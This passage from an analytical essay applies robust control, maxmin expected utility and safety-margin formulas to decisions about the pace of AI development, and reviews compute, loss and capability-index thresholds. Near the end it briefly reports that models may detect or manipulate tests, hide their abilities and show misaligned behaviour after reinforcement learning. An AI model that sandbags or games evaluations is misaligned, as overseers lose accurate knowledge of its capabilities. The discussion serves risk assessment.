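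Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on people's preferences. One condition, about hedging, is that if you don't care which colour you bet on in the second urn, you should like tossing a coin to pick the colour at least as much as either bet, because the toss gives you exactly an even chance of winning whatever the mix. Another is that if you prefer one option to a second, you should still prefer it when both are combined with the same chance of the same sure prize. They proved that anyone who meets these and a few more ordinary conditions chooses as if ranking options by their lowest expected value over some set of models.

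In the worked example, full speed and slower development both have their lowest expected values under the pessimistic model. Full speed scores 70, slower development 85.5 and stopping 40, so slower development ranks first. Full speed would score 0 under plain maximin, because a catastrophe is possible, but it scores 70 under the new rule because that rule uses the probabilities inside each model.

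As with minimax regret, the 90% weight on the optimistic model does not affect this result. The society could use the weights by considering a narrower set, such as all mixtures that give the pessimistic model a weight of 20% or less. Full speed would then score 92.4 and slower development 88.4. Slower development scores higher only if the set includes mixtures that give the pessimistic model a weight of more than about 36%.

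A wider set of models can lead to much more caution. If the society also considers a model in which both speeds carry more than a 60% chance of catastrophe, stopping ranks first. If it considers one in which catastrophe is certain at either speed, the rule reduces to plain maximin. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem doesn't determine which models to include, since it shows only that some set fits a person's preferences. The set also has a sharp boundary, like Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic.

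### An opponent who pays to change the probabilities

Hansen and Sargent's method, described in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (2014), has no such sharp boundary. It treats the decision as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The planner starts with a baseline model and chooses an option. An imagined opponent then changes the probabilities to make that option look as bad as possible, but incurs a penalty that rises with the size of the change.

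They measure the size of the change by its relative entropy. If the baseline model gives outcome i a probability pᵢ and the opponent changes it to qᵢ, the relative entropy is

Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

where ln is the natural logarithm and Σ means adding up over all the outcomes. It is zero if the opponent changes nothing, and it rises faster and faster as the probabilities move away from the baseline. In the worked example, raising the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 4.8% to 10% has a relative entropy of about 0.02, raising it to 30% about 0.33, and raising it to 59% about 1.1.

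The opponent's penalty is the relative entropy multiplied by θ (theta), a number that the planner chooses. A high θ makes changes expensive, so it suits a planner who trusts the baseline model. For an option whose outcomes are worth uᵢ, the opponent looks for the probabilities that minimise

Σ qᵢuᵢ + θ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, solve this problem in a general form, but the argument is short for a list of separate outcomes. At the minimum, the opponent can't gain by moving a little probability from one outcome to another. That is true only if uᵢ + θ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ) is the same for every outcome. Call this common value S. Rearranging gives

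qᵢ = pᵢ e^((S − uᵢ)/θ)

so the opponent shifts probability towards the outcomes with the lowest value. The new probabilities must add up to 1, which fixes S:

S = −θ ln Σ pᵢ e^(−uᵢ/θ) = −θ ln E[e^(−u/θ)]

E means the average under the baseline model. The total that the opponent was trying to minimise is an average of values that all equal S, so the total is S too. S is therefore the option's score, and the planner chooses the option with the highest score.

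The table applies this to the worked example, with the average probabilities as the baseline model.

| θ | Full speed | Slower | Stopping | Chance of catastrophe the opponent sets, full speed | Same, slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (expected value) | 95.2 | 88.7 | 40 | 4.8% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 92.1 | 88.0 | 40 | 12% | 3% |
| 50 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 40 | 27% | 8% |
| 30 | 75.0 | 82.9 | 40 | 59% | 22% |
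| 10 | 30.4 | 42.6 | 40 | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| 5 | 15.2 | 21.3 | 40 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Full speed scores highest when θ is above about 50, slower development when it is between about 9.4 and 50, and stopping when it is below about 9.4. A very high θ gives the same answer as expected value. As θ approaches zero, the scores approach 0, 0 and 40, the worst-case outcomes that maximin compares.

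When θ is 30, the opponent raises the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 4.8% to 59%. This lowers the expected value to 41.4 points, and the penalty adds back 33.6, for a score of 75.0. With slower development, the opponent raises the chance of catastrophe only to 22%, because the penalty for raising the risk to a given level is larger when the baseline risk is smaller.

The penalty removes two of the problems with maximin. Suppose θ is 10 and safety researchers halve the chance of catastrophe under slower development, from 1.4% to 0.7%. The score for slower development rises from 42.6 to 49.4, even though the opponent treats a catastrophe as almost certain in both cases. Under maximin, the same improvement would not change the score. Trivial risks also have little effect. With θ at 5, adding a one-in-a-million chance of extinction from a pandemic lowers the score for stopping by less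 than 0.02 points, whereas under maximin it would make all three options equally bad.

### Doubting the weights instead of the models

These scores combine the society's two models into a single average model that might be wrong. But the society might trust both models and doubt only the 90% weight on the optimistic one. Hansen (2026), in *Robust Policy Assessment and Intertemporal Valuation*, separates these doubts into ambiguity, when people don't know which of several models is best, and misspecification, when a model may give wrong probabilities in ways they can't describe in advance.

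The same formula works for ambiguity if the opponent can change only the weights on the models. Full speed and slower development then tie at about 88.7 points when θ is 10. At that θ, the opponent raises the weight on the pessimistic model from 10% to 65% against full speed, but only to 14% against slower development. With a lower θ, slower development ranks first.

Stopping never ranks first in this version, however low θ is. Slower development scores at least 85.5 points, its score when the opponent puts all the weight on the pessimistic model. Anyone who uses robust control to argue for stopping must therefore doubt the pessimistic model too, and think the risk of going slower could be far above 5%.

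### Is the pessimism believable?

In robust control, the planner decides how cautious to be by choosing θ, but nobody has an intuition for how high θ should be. Hansen suggests trying many values and looking at the probabilities the opponent chooses for each. He stresses that these probabilities are not the planner's beliefs. A planner who uses a θ of 30 wants a decision that holds up reasonably well if the danger turns out to be much greater than the baseline, and does not believe the opponent's 59% chance of catastrophe at full speed.

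The probabilities still show how pessimistic the planner must be to reach each recommendation. The planner ranks slower development above full speed only if it guards against a risk of at least 27% at full speed, close to the 30% in the pessimistic model. The 59% is nearly 12 times the median answer in the researchers' survey that Kauk examined, though still within the middle 90% of answers. The planner ranks stopping first only if it treats a catastrophe as almost certain even after slowing down, which very few researchers believe.

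Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, recommend a statistical test of how much doubt is plausible. An analyst must decide whether some data came from the baseline model or from the opponent's distorted one, and picks whichever model makes the data more likely. The detection-error probability is the average of the analyst's chance of being wrong when the baseline is true and the chance of being wrong when the distorted model is true. If it is near 50%, the analyst can't use the data to tell the models apart, so the planner has reason to worry about the distorted one. If it is near zero, the analyst would almost certainly have detected the distorted model, so worrying about it is hard to justify.

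QuantEcon's online lecture *Doubts or Variability?* applies the test to a stock market puzzle. American shares have earned so much more than safe investments that a standard economic model can explain the gap only if investors dislike risk intensely. One version of the model needs a risk-aversion coefficient of about 50, while the equivalent number in Jones's tables, γ, is between 1 and 3. The economist Robert Lucas objected that nobody had found such strong risk aversion in the insurance people buy or in the extra pay for jobs with unpredictable earnings.

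Francisco Barillas, Hansen and Sargent answered that investors might instead doubt their model of economic growth. The two explanations lead to the same choices, because robust control with one baseline model ranks options exactly as expected value would if each outcome were worth −e^(−u/θ). To see how much doubt they needed, they used a formula for the detection-error probability:

Φ(−|w|√T / 2)

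w is how far the distorted model shifts the average of each observation, measured in standard deviations, T is the number of observations, and Φ gives the chance that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. With 235 quarters of American data, a risk-aversion coefficient of about 15 corresponds to a detection-error probability of 30%, a coefficient of 34 to 10%, and a coefficient of 50 to about 3%. Doubt about the model can plausibly replace a great deal of risk aversion, but replacing a coefficient of 50 would require investors to fear a model that 59 years of data would usually show to be wrong.

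The test is much less useful for an AI catastrophe. Suppose an analyst could watch full-speed development in several separate worlds and wanted to tell a 4.8% chance of catastrophe from a 59% chance. The detection-error probability would be 23% after observing one world and 6% after observing five. But no such trials have taken place, so T is zero and the formula gives 50% for any distortion. The test therefore can't rule out either a θ of 5 or a θ of 50.

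Other evidence can help a little. If the distorted model also predicted many small accidents, analysts could check it against accident records. But the planner may fear a model that fits all existing records and differs only in what happens once AI becomes much more capable. The test would not count against that model, and a planner who therefore guarded against any such model would end up close to maximin.

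The data can't determine θ, so someone has to choose it. Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, say that researchers shouldn't impose a particular level of caution on society, so they report results for several levels and leave the choice to others. Two governments with the same forecasts could therefore both use robust control but choose different values of θ and reach opposite decisions about AI.

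### Averaging over the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk, also called expected shortfall, is another rule between expected value and maximin, but it doesn't involve an imagined opponent. Financial analysts use it to measure how badly an investment could do. They pick a probability, such as 5%, and average the outcomes in the worst 5% of cases.

At full speed, catastrophes make up 4.8 percentage points of the worst 5% of outcomes. The other 0.2 points are successes worth 100, so the average across the worst 5% is 0.2 ÷ 5 × 100 = 4. With slower development, catastrophes make up only 1.4 of the 5 points, and the average is 64.8.

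| Share of outcomes | Full speed | Slower | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (expected value) | 95.2 | 88.7 | 40 |
| Worst 10% | 52 | 77.4 | 40 |
| Worst 5% | 4 | 64.8 | 40 |
| Worst 1% | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Slower development ranks first for any share between about 2.5% and 35%, so people who disagree about exactly how cautious to be could still agree on it.

This rule is also a special case of Gilboa and Schmeidler's. Averaging over the worst 5% is the same as taking the lowest expected value across all models in which no outcome is more than 20 times as likely as in the baseline. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe rises from 4.8% to as much as 96%, which gives a score of 4. With slower development, it rises from 1.4% to as much as 28%, which gives a score of 64.8.

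The share is easier to explain to a minister than θ, but it creates a sharp threshold. The score is 0 whenever the chance of catastrophe is larger than the share. With a share of 5%, cutting the full-speed risk from 30% to 6% would leave the score at 0, while cutting it from 5% to 4% would raise the score from 0 to 20. Under robust control, every reduction in risk raises the score.

In another version of Hansen and Sargent's method, the opponent faces no penalty but can't exceed a fixed limit on relative entropy. This rule is again a case of Gilboa and Schmeidler's. In the worked example, full speed scores 83.1 and slower development 81.6 when the limit is 0.1. When the limit is 0.5, they score 62.8 and 67.9, so slower development ranks first.

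### What happens in climate policy

Barnett, Hansen and colleagues use robust control in a detailed model of climate change. In the model, a planner decides how much carbon the economy emits and how much to invest in ordinary capital and in research into a technology that would end emissions. The planner has 144 estimates of how strongly emissions warm the planet and 20 possible curves for the damage from severe warming. At some point between 1.5 and 2.5 degrees of warming, the planner learns which damage curve is right. The planner doesn't know when the research will succeed.

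| | No doubt | Some doubt | More doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending, share of output | 0.63% | 1.44% | 3.34% |
| Emissions, billion tonnes of carbon | 9.32 | 9.01 | 8.48 |
| Chance that the breakthrough comes before the news about damage | 60% | 47% | 22% |

The last row shows the pessimism behind each column, as the 59% does in the worked example. Doubt changes research spending far more than emissions. In the last column, the planner spends more than five times as much on research as a planner with no doubts, but cuts emissions by only 9%.

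Doubt about the technology accounts for most of the extra research. In the most cautious case, research spending rises to 2.23% of output when the technology is the only source of doubt. It rises to 0.71% when only damage is in doubt, and to 0.64% when only the strength of the climate's response to emissions is in doubt. When only the productivity of ordinary capital is in doubt, spending falls slightly, to 0.58%.

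A planner who is more pessimistic about research may still spend more on it, because a breakthrough would end the planner's worry about the climate, and that relief is worth more to a planner with more doubts. As doubt increases, research spending rises from 0.75% of output to 2.88%. Doubt also makes research less attractive by delaying the expected breakthrough. In a simplified version of the model where only the breakthrough is uncertain, the median date of success moves from 33 years away to 43 or 66. This effect is usually the smaller of the two, but with extreme doubt the planner expects too little from research to keep spending as much, and spending falls back to 1.55%.

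Barnett and colleagues treat their numbers as illustrations because their model is too simple to fit closely to data. *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025), a summary by the publisher KeAi of work by Peixin Liu, Hao Wang and Lihong Zhang, describes a different model in which aversion to ambiguity can raise or lower the best emissions cut. Without ambiguity, the best policy cuts emissions by 51.49%. Aversion to ambiguity about how sensitive the climate is raises the cut to 56.93%, and aversion to ambiguity about economic damage raises it to 54.11%. If the ambiguity is about the cost of cutting emissions, aversion to it lowers the cut to 48.79%.

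These changes are modest. But Liu and his colleagues also find that the best cut can shrink sharply or disappear if the planner suspects that scientists have overstated climate change or its damage. Different sources of doubt can reinforce or offset each other, depending on how the planner thinks they are related.

### What carries over to AI

Doubt doesn't always favour caution. In the worked example, the society was unsure how dangerous AI was but assumed that slowing down would help. Suppose it adds a third model in which the chance of catastrophe is 30% at either speed, perhaps because nobody uses the extra time to make AI safer. The lowest expected value of slower development falls to 90 × 70%, or 63 points. The lowest for full speed is still 70, so full speed now ranks first.

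Doubt about the cost of going slower has a similar effect. If success at the slower pace might be worth only 70 points instead of 90, and the risk is what the pessimistic model assumes, slower development scores 66.5, again below full speed. Doubt about the benefits of full speed has the opposite effect. If success at full speed might be worth only 80 points, its score falls to 56. Someone who argues that uncertainty supports a slowdown therefore has to explain why the danger is more uncertain than the effects of the slowdown.

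The results on research may also apply to AI safety. A method that made powerful AI reliably safe would be roughly like a clean technology for the climate, so people who are very unsure how great the danger is might spend much more on finding one while slowing development only a little. The comparison depends on people being able to tell when they have succeeded. They can measure whether an economy has stopped emitting carbon, but developers could wrongly believe that they had made an AI system safe, and the danger would then continue.

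Robust control also needs a baseline model, and the comparison with climate change is weakest here. Carpenter and colleagues point out that climate scientists can measure things such as temperatures, sea levels and extinction rates, and have physical and ecological models that predict them. The 144 estimates in the climate study come from that work. The baseline for AI is an average of people's judgements, and if it is poor, robust control may guard against the wrong errors.

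The opponent can't add an outcome that the baseline leaves out, either. If the baseline gives an event zero probability, giving it any positive probability makes the relative entropy infinite, so no penalty is low enough to allow it. Stopping scores 40 at every θ in the worked example only because both models say it removes the danger completely. Robust control therefore offers no protection against catastrophes that nobody has thought of yet, in Carpenter and colleagues' terms. A planner can get around this by including a general category for catastrophes of any kind, but the category's baseline probability would be a guess.

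The losses in the climate models are also much smaller than extinction. In the simplified version of Barnett and colleagues' model, 3.5 degrees of warming costs nearly 20% of consumption. Robust control is extremely sensitive to a loss many times larger than θ, because the score depends on an exponential. In the worked example with θ at 30, stopping ranks first if a catastrophe is worth less than about −82 points, compared with −3,480 under expected value.

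When the possible loss is immense, the probability of a catastrophe hardly matters. Suppose a catastrophe is worth minus a billion points and θ is still 30. If slower development cut the chance of catastrophe to one in ten million, that rarity would add only about 480 points to a score of roughly minus a billion. A planner who used the method this way would give up almost anything to remove the last trace of risk, which is a more extreme form of the fanaticism that Beckstead and Thomas describe. Raising θ along with the stakes would avoid this, since both are measured in points, but the planner would then be choosing θ to get an acceptable answer.

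## How large should a safety margin be?

Robust control ranks options that are already defined, but AI developers also have to decide how far to go along a continuous scale of capability. If danger begins somewhere on that scale and nobody knows exactly where, developers can stop short of the estimated danger point. Widening this safety margin makes them less likely to reach the real danger point, but it also means forgoing more benefits that would have been safe.

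### Safety factors in engineering

Engineers usually express a margin as a safety factor, which is the load a structure can bear divided by the greatest load they expect it to carry. American rules require a factor of 1.5 for most of an airliner's structure. The factor for the steel ropes of passenger lifts is usually between about 8 and 12. Extra steel costs little in a lift shaft, whereas extra weight on an aircraft makes every flight more expensive.

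Some of the extra strength allows for variation, since batches of steel differ and people overload lifts. Some allows for errors in the designer's measurements and calculations. The rest is for kinds of failure the designer didn't think of, and it is least dependable against these. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State was strong enough for the steady wind pressure its designers had allowed for, but in 1940 a wind of about 40 miles an hour made the deck twist until it broke apart.

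The same safety factor can mean very different levels of safety. Suppose a beam can carry 150 tonnes on average and the average load is 100 tonnes, a safety factor of 1.5. If strength and load vary independently, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 tonnes, the load exceeds the strength in about one case in 5,000. If the standard deviations are 20 tonnes, the load exceeds the strength in about one case in 26.

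Engineers learn how much the strength of beams and aircraft wings varies by loading them until they break. AI developers have no such test for a catastrophe, so they have to estimate both the danger point and how far off that estimate could be.

### Deriving a margin

Suppose each unit of capability is worth b and crossing the danger point costs L. (In the break-even rule, L stood for capability lost.) A developer that stops at capability x gets an expected value of

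bx − L × F(x)

where F(x) is the chance that the danger point lies below x. Going one unit further adds b. It also adds an expected loss of L × f(x), where f(x) is the probability density of the danger point, or the chance per unit of capability that it lies just there. The developer should continue while the gain is larger and stop where

b = L × f(x)

The margin then depends on the shape of the error in the estimate. If the error is normal with a standard deviation of σ (sigma), the best margin, in multiples of σ, is

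√(2 ln(L / (bσ√(2π))))

A Cauchy distribution is also bell-shaped, but very large errors are much more common. It has no standard deviation, so σ here is its scale, the distance from the centre that contains half of all errors. The best margin becomes

√(L / (πbσ) − 1)

| L, as a multiple of b × σ | Margin, normal error | Chance of crossing anyway | Margin, Cauchy error | Chance of crossing anyway |
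|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7σ | 0.33% | 5.6σ | 5.7% |
| 1,000 | 3.5σ | 0.027% | 17.8σ | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 4.1σ | 0.0023% | 56.4σ | 0.56% |

These results assume that the gains from crossing the danger point never make up for L. The equation has a second solution above the estimated danger point. Beyond that solution, each further unit of capability adds more value than it puts at risk, because the developer has probably crossed the danger point already. If capability stayed worth b per unit without limit, a developer facing the smallest L in the table would do better by going about 97σ past the estimate. This reasoning fails for extinction, since nobody would be left to benefit, but it could hold for a disaster that people survive.

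If the error is normally distributed, the exact stakes have little effect on the margin. Starting from the middle row, doubling L widens the margin by 6%, while doubling σ widens it by 88%. Two people who disagree by a factor of ten about how bad a catastrophe would be should choose margins less than one σ apart.

With a Cauchy error, doubling either the stakes or σ widens the margin by roughly 41%. Changing the shape of the error has a larger effect, making the margin five times as wide in the middle row. The choice of shape is also hard to avoid. Under standard assumptions, the Student's t-distribution in Weitzman's theorem becomes a Cauchy when people have only two observations, and nobody has observed even one AI catastrophe.

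Better measurement lets a developer go further at lower risk. In the middle row, if the error is normal, halving σ lets the developer go further by 1.6 times the original σ and still cuts the chance of crossing by about half.

The worked example shows how much a society can save by choosing where to stop. If its options are treated as points on one scale, the society can stop anywhere between the 40 points it already has and the 100 it could reach. A normal error centred on 131.3 points, with a σ of 18.8, reproduces the example's average risks of 4.8% at 100 points and 1.4% at 90.

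If a catastrophe is worth 0, the margin is 23 points and the society can go all the way to 100. If it is worth −190, the value at which full speed and slower development tied, the society should stop at about 95. At −3,480, where slower development was worth no more than the 40 points from stopping, a society that can stop anywhere would go to about 76 and get an expected value of about 70. With a Cauchy error of the same centre and scale, however, the margin would be 145 points, which is more than the distance from zero to the estimated danger point, so the society should stop where it is.

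### Buffers in effective compute

AI companies first set their margins in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines a model as having four times the effective compute of an older one if it performs as well as the older one would have with four times the training computation. The measure is convenient because developers can track it during training.

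In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to testing for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute or every three months. It also planned a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the point where its tests would trigger a warning and the dangerous level. The buffer had to be larger than the fourfold interval between tests, or a model could reach the dangerous level before the next test. A sixfold buffer covers a fourfold increase and leaves a factor of 1.5 for errors in the tests.

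Anthropic removed the sixfold buffer in the second version, in October 2024, explaining that the science of testing was not "currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". It kept the fourfold interval but allowed six months between tests instead of three, because frequent tests had left its teams too little time to develop better ones.

In the formula's terms, Anthropic was admitting that it didn't know σ, which is a reason for a wider margin. The second version did provide a wider margin in another form, by requiring staff to make the case that a model was far enough below each dangerous level. If they couldn't, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed that level. In May 2025 the company applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 on these grounds, without having established that the model had crossed one. A rule like this makes the company more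 cautious when it is less certain, although the company itself decides whether the case is good enough.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains neither a compute interval nor a numerical buffer. The third version, which dates from February 2026, relies on risk reports every three to six months, with extra reports for significantly more capable models. It also ended the company's commitment to pause on its own. Anthropic would consider the threshold for AI that automates AI research crossed if, among other conditions, it saw or expected progress at twice the normal rate. The company revised this definition in April and July 2026, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It adds that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with milder requirements, might be sensible. Such thresholds would in effect restore a safety margin.

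Under its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of further training. The company later added alert thresholds to its tests. A score above one means a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of testing. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, though the company judged that it had not reached the dangerous level. Anthropic's second policy had a similar early checkpoint. The company could rule out a model's ability to automate AI research by showing that the model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

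### How long a compute margin lasts

Suppose a government caps training computation at a quarter of the amount it considers dangerous. As algorithms improve, developers get the same performance from less computation, so the fourfold margin shrinks even if everyone obeys the cap. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency increases about sixfold a year. At that rate, the margin lasts ln 4 / ln 6 = 0.77 years, or about nine months.

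| Yearly gain | What it includes | Fourfold margin lasts | Sixfold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | Algorithms only, as assumed in Anthropic's 2025 policy | 16 months | 21 months | 27 months |
| 6 times | Algorithms, as estimated by Ho and colleagues | 9 months | 12 months | 15 months |
| 35 times | Algorithms, larger training runs and improvements after training, in Anthropic's 2025 policy | 5 months | 6 months | 8 months |

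The last row applies where nobody caps computation. It suggests that even the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy amounted to only about six months of ordinary progress.

The rate of improvement is uncertain. GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models whether AI research could keep accelerating without extra computing power or people. Uncertainty about efficiency gains accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, more than all the other inputs combined.

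Training efficiency may not improve at a single rate across all sizes of training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and large ones 4 times as efficient. A company that measured this technique only in small experiments would think it had used very little of a fourfold safety margin, when a large run would use all of it. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress often enough to keep this distortion small, and asks them to publish the data that would show whether they do.

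### The 10^26 threshold

Lawmakers have mostly set thresholds in raw computation, which is easier to define than effective compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26 operations to define frontier models, while the European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models above 10^25 pose systemic risk. These laws give developers of models above the thresholds extra duties, such as reporting serious incidents, but do not forbid training them. The thresholds still need a margin, because they are useful only if dangerous models lie above them.

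In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. Some of them had set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. In early 2025, Anthropic had told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger, according to Simon Willison's Weblog. Better algorithms made much of that expected growth unnecessary. Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any training run exceeding 10^26 operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of his post.

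Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, concluded that a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs on its own could miss highly capable models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 FLOPs for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently.

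David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower figure, 10^25 operations, would raise costs for smaller developers and favor richer laboratories. He points out that it is about 100 times below the 10^27 operations associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Limiting the rule to large developers partly addresses his objection. Anthropic's disclosure also weakens his comparison, since some frontier models were evidently within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold.

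If efficiency improves sixfold each year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets only about 15 months of progress. To keep covering models of the same capability, the threshold would have to fall from 10^26 to 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. Eventually it would cover many developers with no frontier model, which would make Sacks's objection much stronger.

The disclosure matters more for treaties that rely on inspectors finding large computing clusters. backslashN (2026) worries in a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that a secret project could soon reach dangerous capabilities with too few computers for anyone to monitor. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covered most of its models, and that the strongest might have used more computation. He calculates that if one needed 3 × 10^26 operations and algorithms have since become three times as efficient,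 a developer would still need 10^26 to match it. On those assumptions, a threshold of 10^26 would only just cover the matching model, and any further improvement in efficiency would put it below the threshold.

### Pretraining loss

If computation is a poor guide to capability, a limit could use a more direct measure of it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a plan in which companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

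Developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and is trained to do more of whatever scores well. They would therefore get a warning before that stage had added any capability, but loss cannot measure the capability it then adds. The table compares loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The two companies measure loss on different text, so the loss figures are comparable only within each company.

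| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that even losses are difficult to compare across companies, because they also depend on the data and on how a model divides text into pieces.

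A safety margin measured in pretraining loss can also run out unexpectedly fast. Cotra and Denain (2026) find in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A margin of 0.05 would have lasted more than two years at the old rate but lasts about four months at the new one. OpenAI's capability scores did not speed up nearly as much, so a given drop in loss also seems to bring a smaller gain in capability than it used to.

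Kaplan also expects a formal limit to change how companies behave. A developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers do not buy a model for its loss. It could also comply honestly by training a smaller model and relying more on later reinforcement learning, which can reward bad behaviour if a task is carelessly designed. Among four Claude models that went through this later training together, Anthropic's automated audits found more misaligned behaviour in the smaller ones. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to notice it was being tested.

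### Margins in capability scores

A capability index measures the finished model, so a company that wanted a lower score would have to make its product worse or lie. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability on one scale, so a model doesn't have to take every test.

The scores still contain errors. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If that interval covers about two standard deviations on each side, σ is around 1.7 points. If L is 1,000 times b × σ, the best margin would be about 6 points for a normal error and 30 for a Cauchy error. The larger margin exceeds the gap between GPT-4o and o3.

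Even a 6-point margin is too small, because the score measures only a model's general ability, and a developer also needs to know which score is dangerous. If the standard deviation for the dangerous score is 10 points, the combined σ is √(1.7² + 10²), or about 10.1. Measuring the model perfectly would reduce it only to 10. Researchers could narrow the margin much more by finding out which capabilities lead to disaster and how well other people's defences would work.

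Tests of particular dangers address that question more directly, but they are slow and noisy. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps in a biological attack, some with an AI model and some without. If each group had 20 people and about half succeeded, the difference between the groups' success rates would have a standard error of 16 percentage points. Halving that error would require 80 people in each group.

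The formula also assumes that each unit of capability is worth the same and that errors are equally large all along the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does. Ten points may be a small improvement near the bottom of an index and a large one near the top. The same margin in points could therefore be wide enough for last year's models but too narrow for this year's.

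Any margin must also be larger than the biggest jump between tests. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points more than Fable 5, and Anthropic's strongest internal model in November 2026 scored 6.9 points more than Fable 5.2, its best public model, as 机器之心 reports. A company with a 5-point margin could have exceeded it in one step. The jumps may grow, since Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability.

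Errors in capability tests are probably asymmetrical, because testers more often miss what a model can do than credit it with something it can't. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes models that keep improving as they use more computation on a task, even beyond the most they used per task in training. A tester with a small computing budget would underestimate what a well-funded attacker could get from the same model. Anthropic also warns in its 2026 policy that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests. A model that hid its abilities could lead testers to underestimate it greatly, which is a reason to expect a fat tail of large underestimates.

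Kaplan would combine several measures. Companies would keep loss as an early warning and add scores for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check the results. Averaging four equally good measures halves σ if their errors are independent, but it doesn't reduce the error that arises when a model conceals its abilities in all four.

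## How should limits change as evidence arrives?

A safety margin reflects what people knew when they set it. If they later learn that the danger is closer or further than they thought, they can move the limit, unless someone has already gone too far. The chance to learn can therefore be a reason to hold back for a while, even for people who care only about expected value.

### Option value

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) develops this argument for wilderness that someone wants to build on. People who build now can't get the wilderness back if they later find that it was worth more than the buildings, whereas people who wait can still build if they find that it was worth little. Keeping the choice open has a value of its own, called option value, which people miss if they treat the decision as now or never.

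The OECD lists three conditions for waiting to have this kind of value. People must be uncertain, the decision must be irreversible, and they must have a chance to learn more. Waiting doesn't help if they will know no more afterwards.

AI development is irreversible in some ways, since nobody can undo an extinction or recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But delay is also irreversible for anyone who dies before a cure arrives. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, complains that irreversibility is poorly defined, since time runs in one direction and any loss is in a sense irreversible. The choice with more option value is the one that leaves people more able to act on what they learn.

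### What learning is worth in the worked example

Suppose the society in the worked example could find out which model of the danger was right before choosing a speed. Nine times out of ten it would learn that the optimistic model was right and choose full speed, worth 98 points. Otherwise it would go slower, worth 85.5. Its expected value would be

0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 85.5 = 96.75

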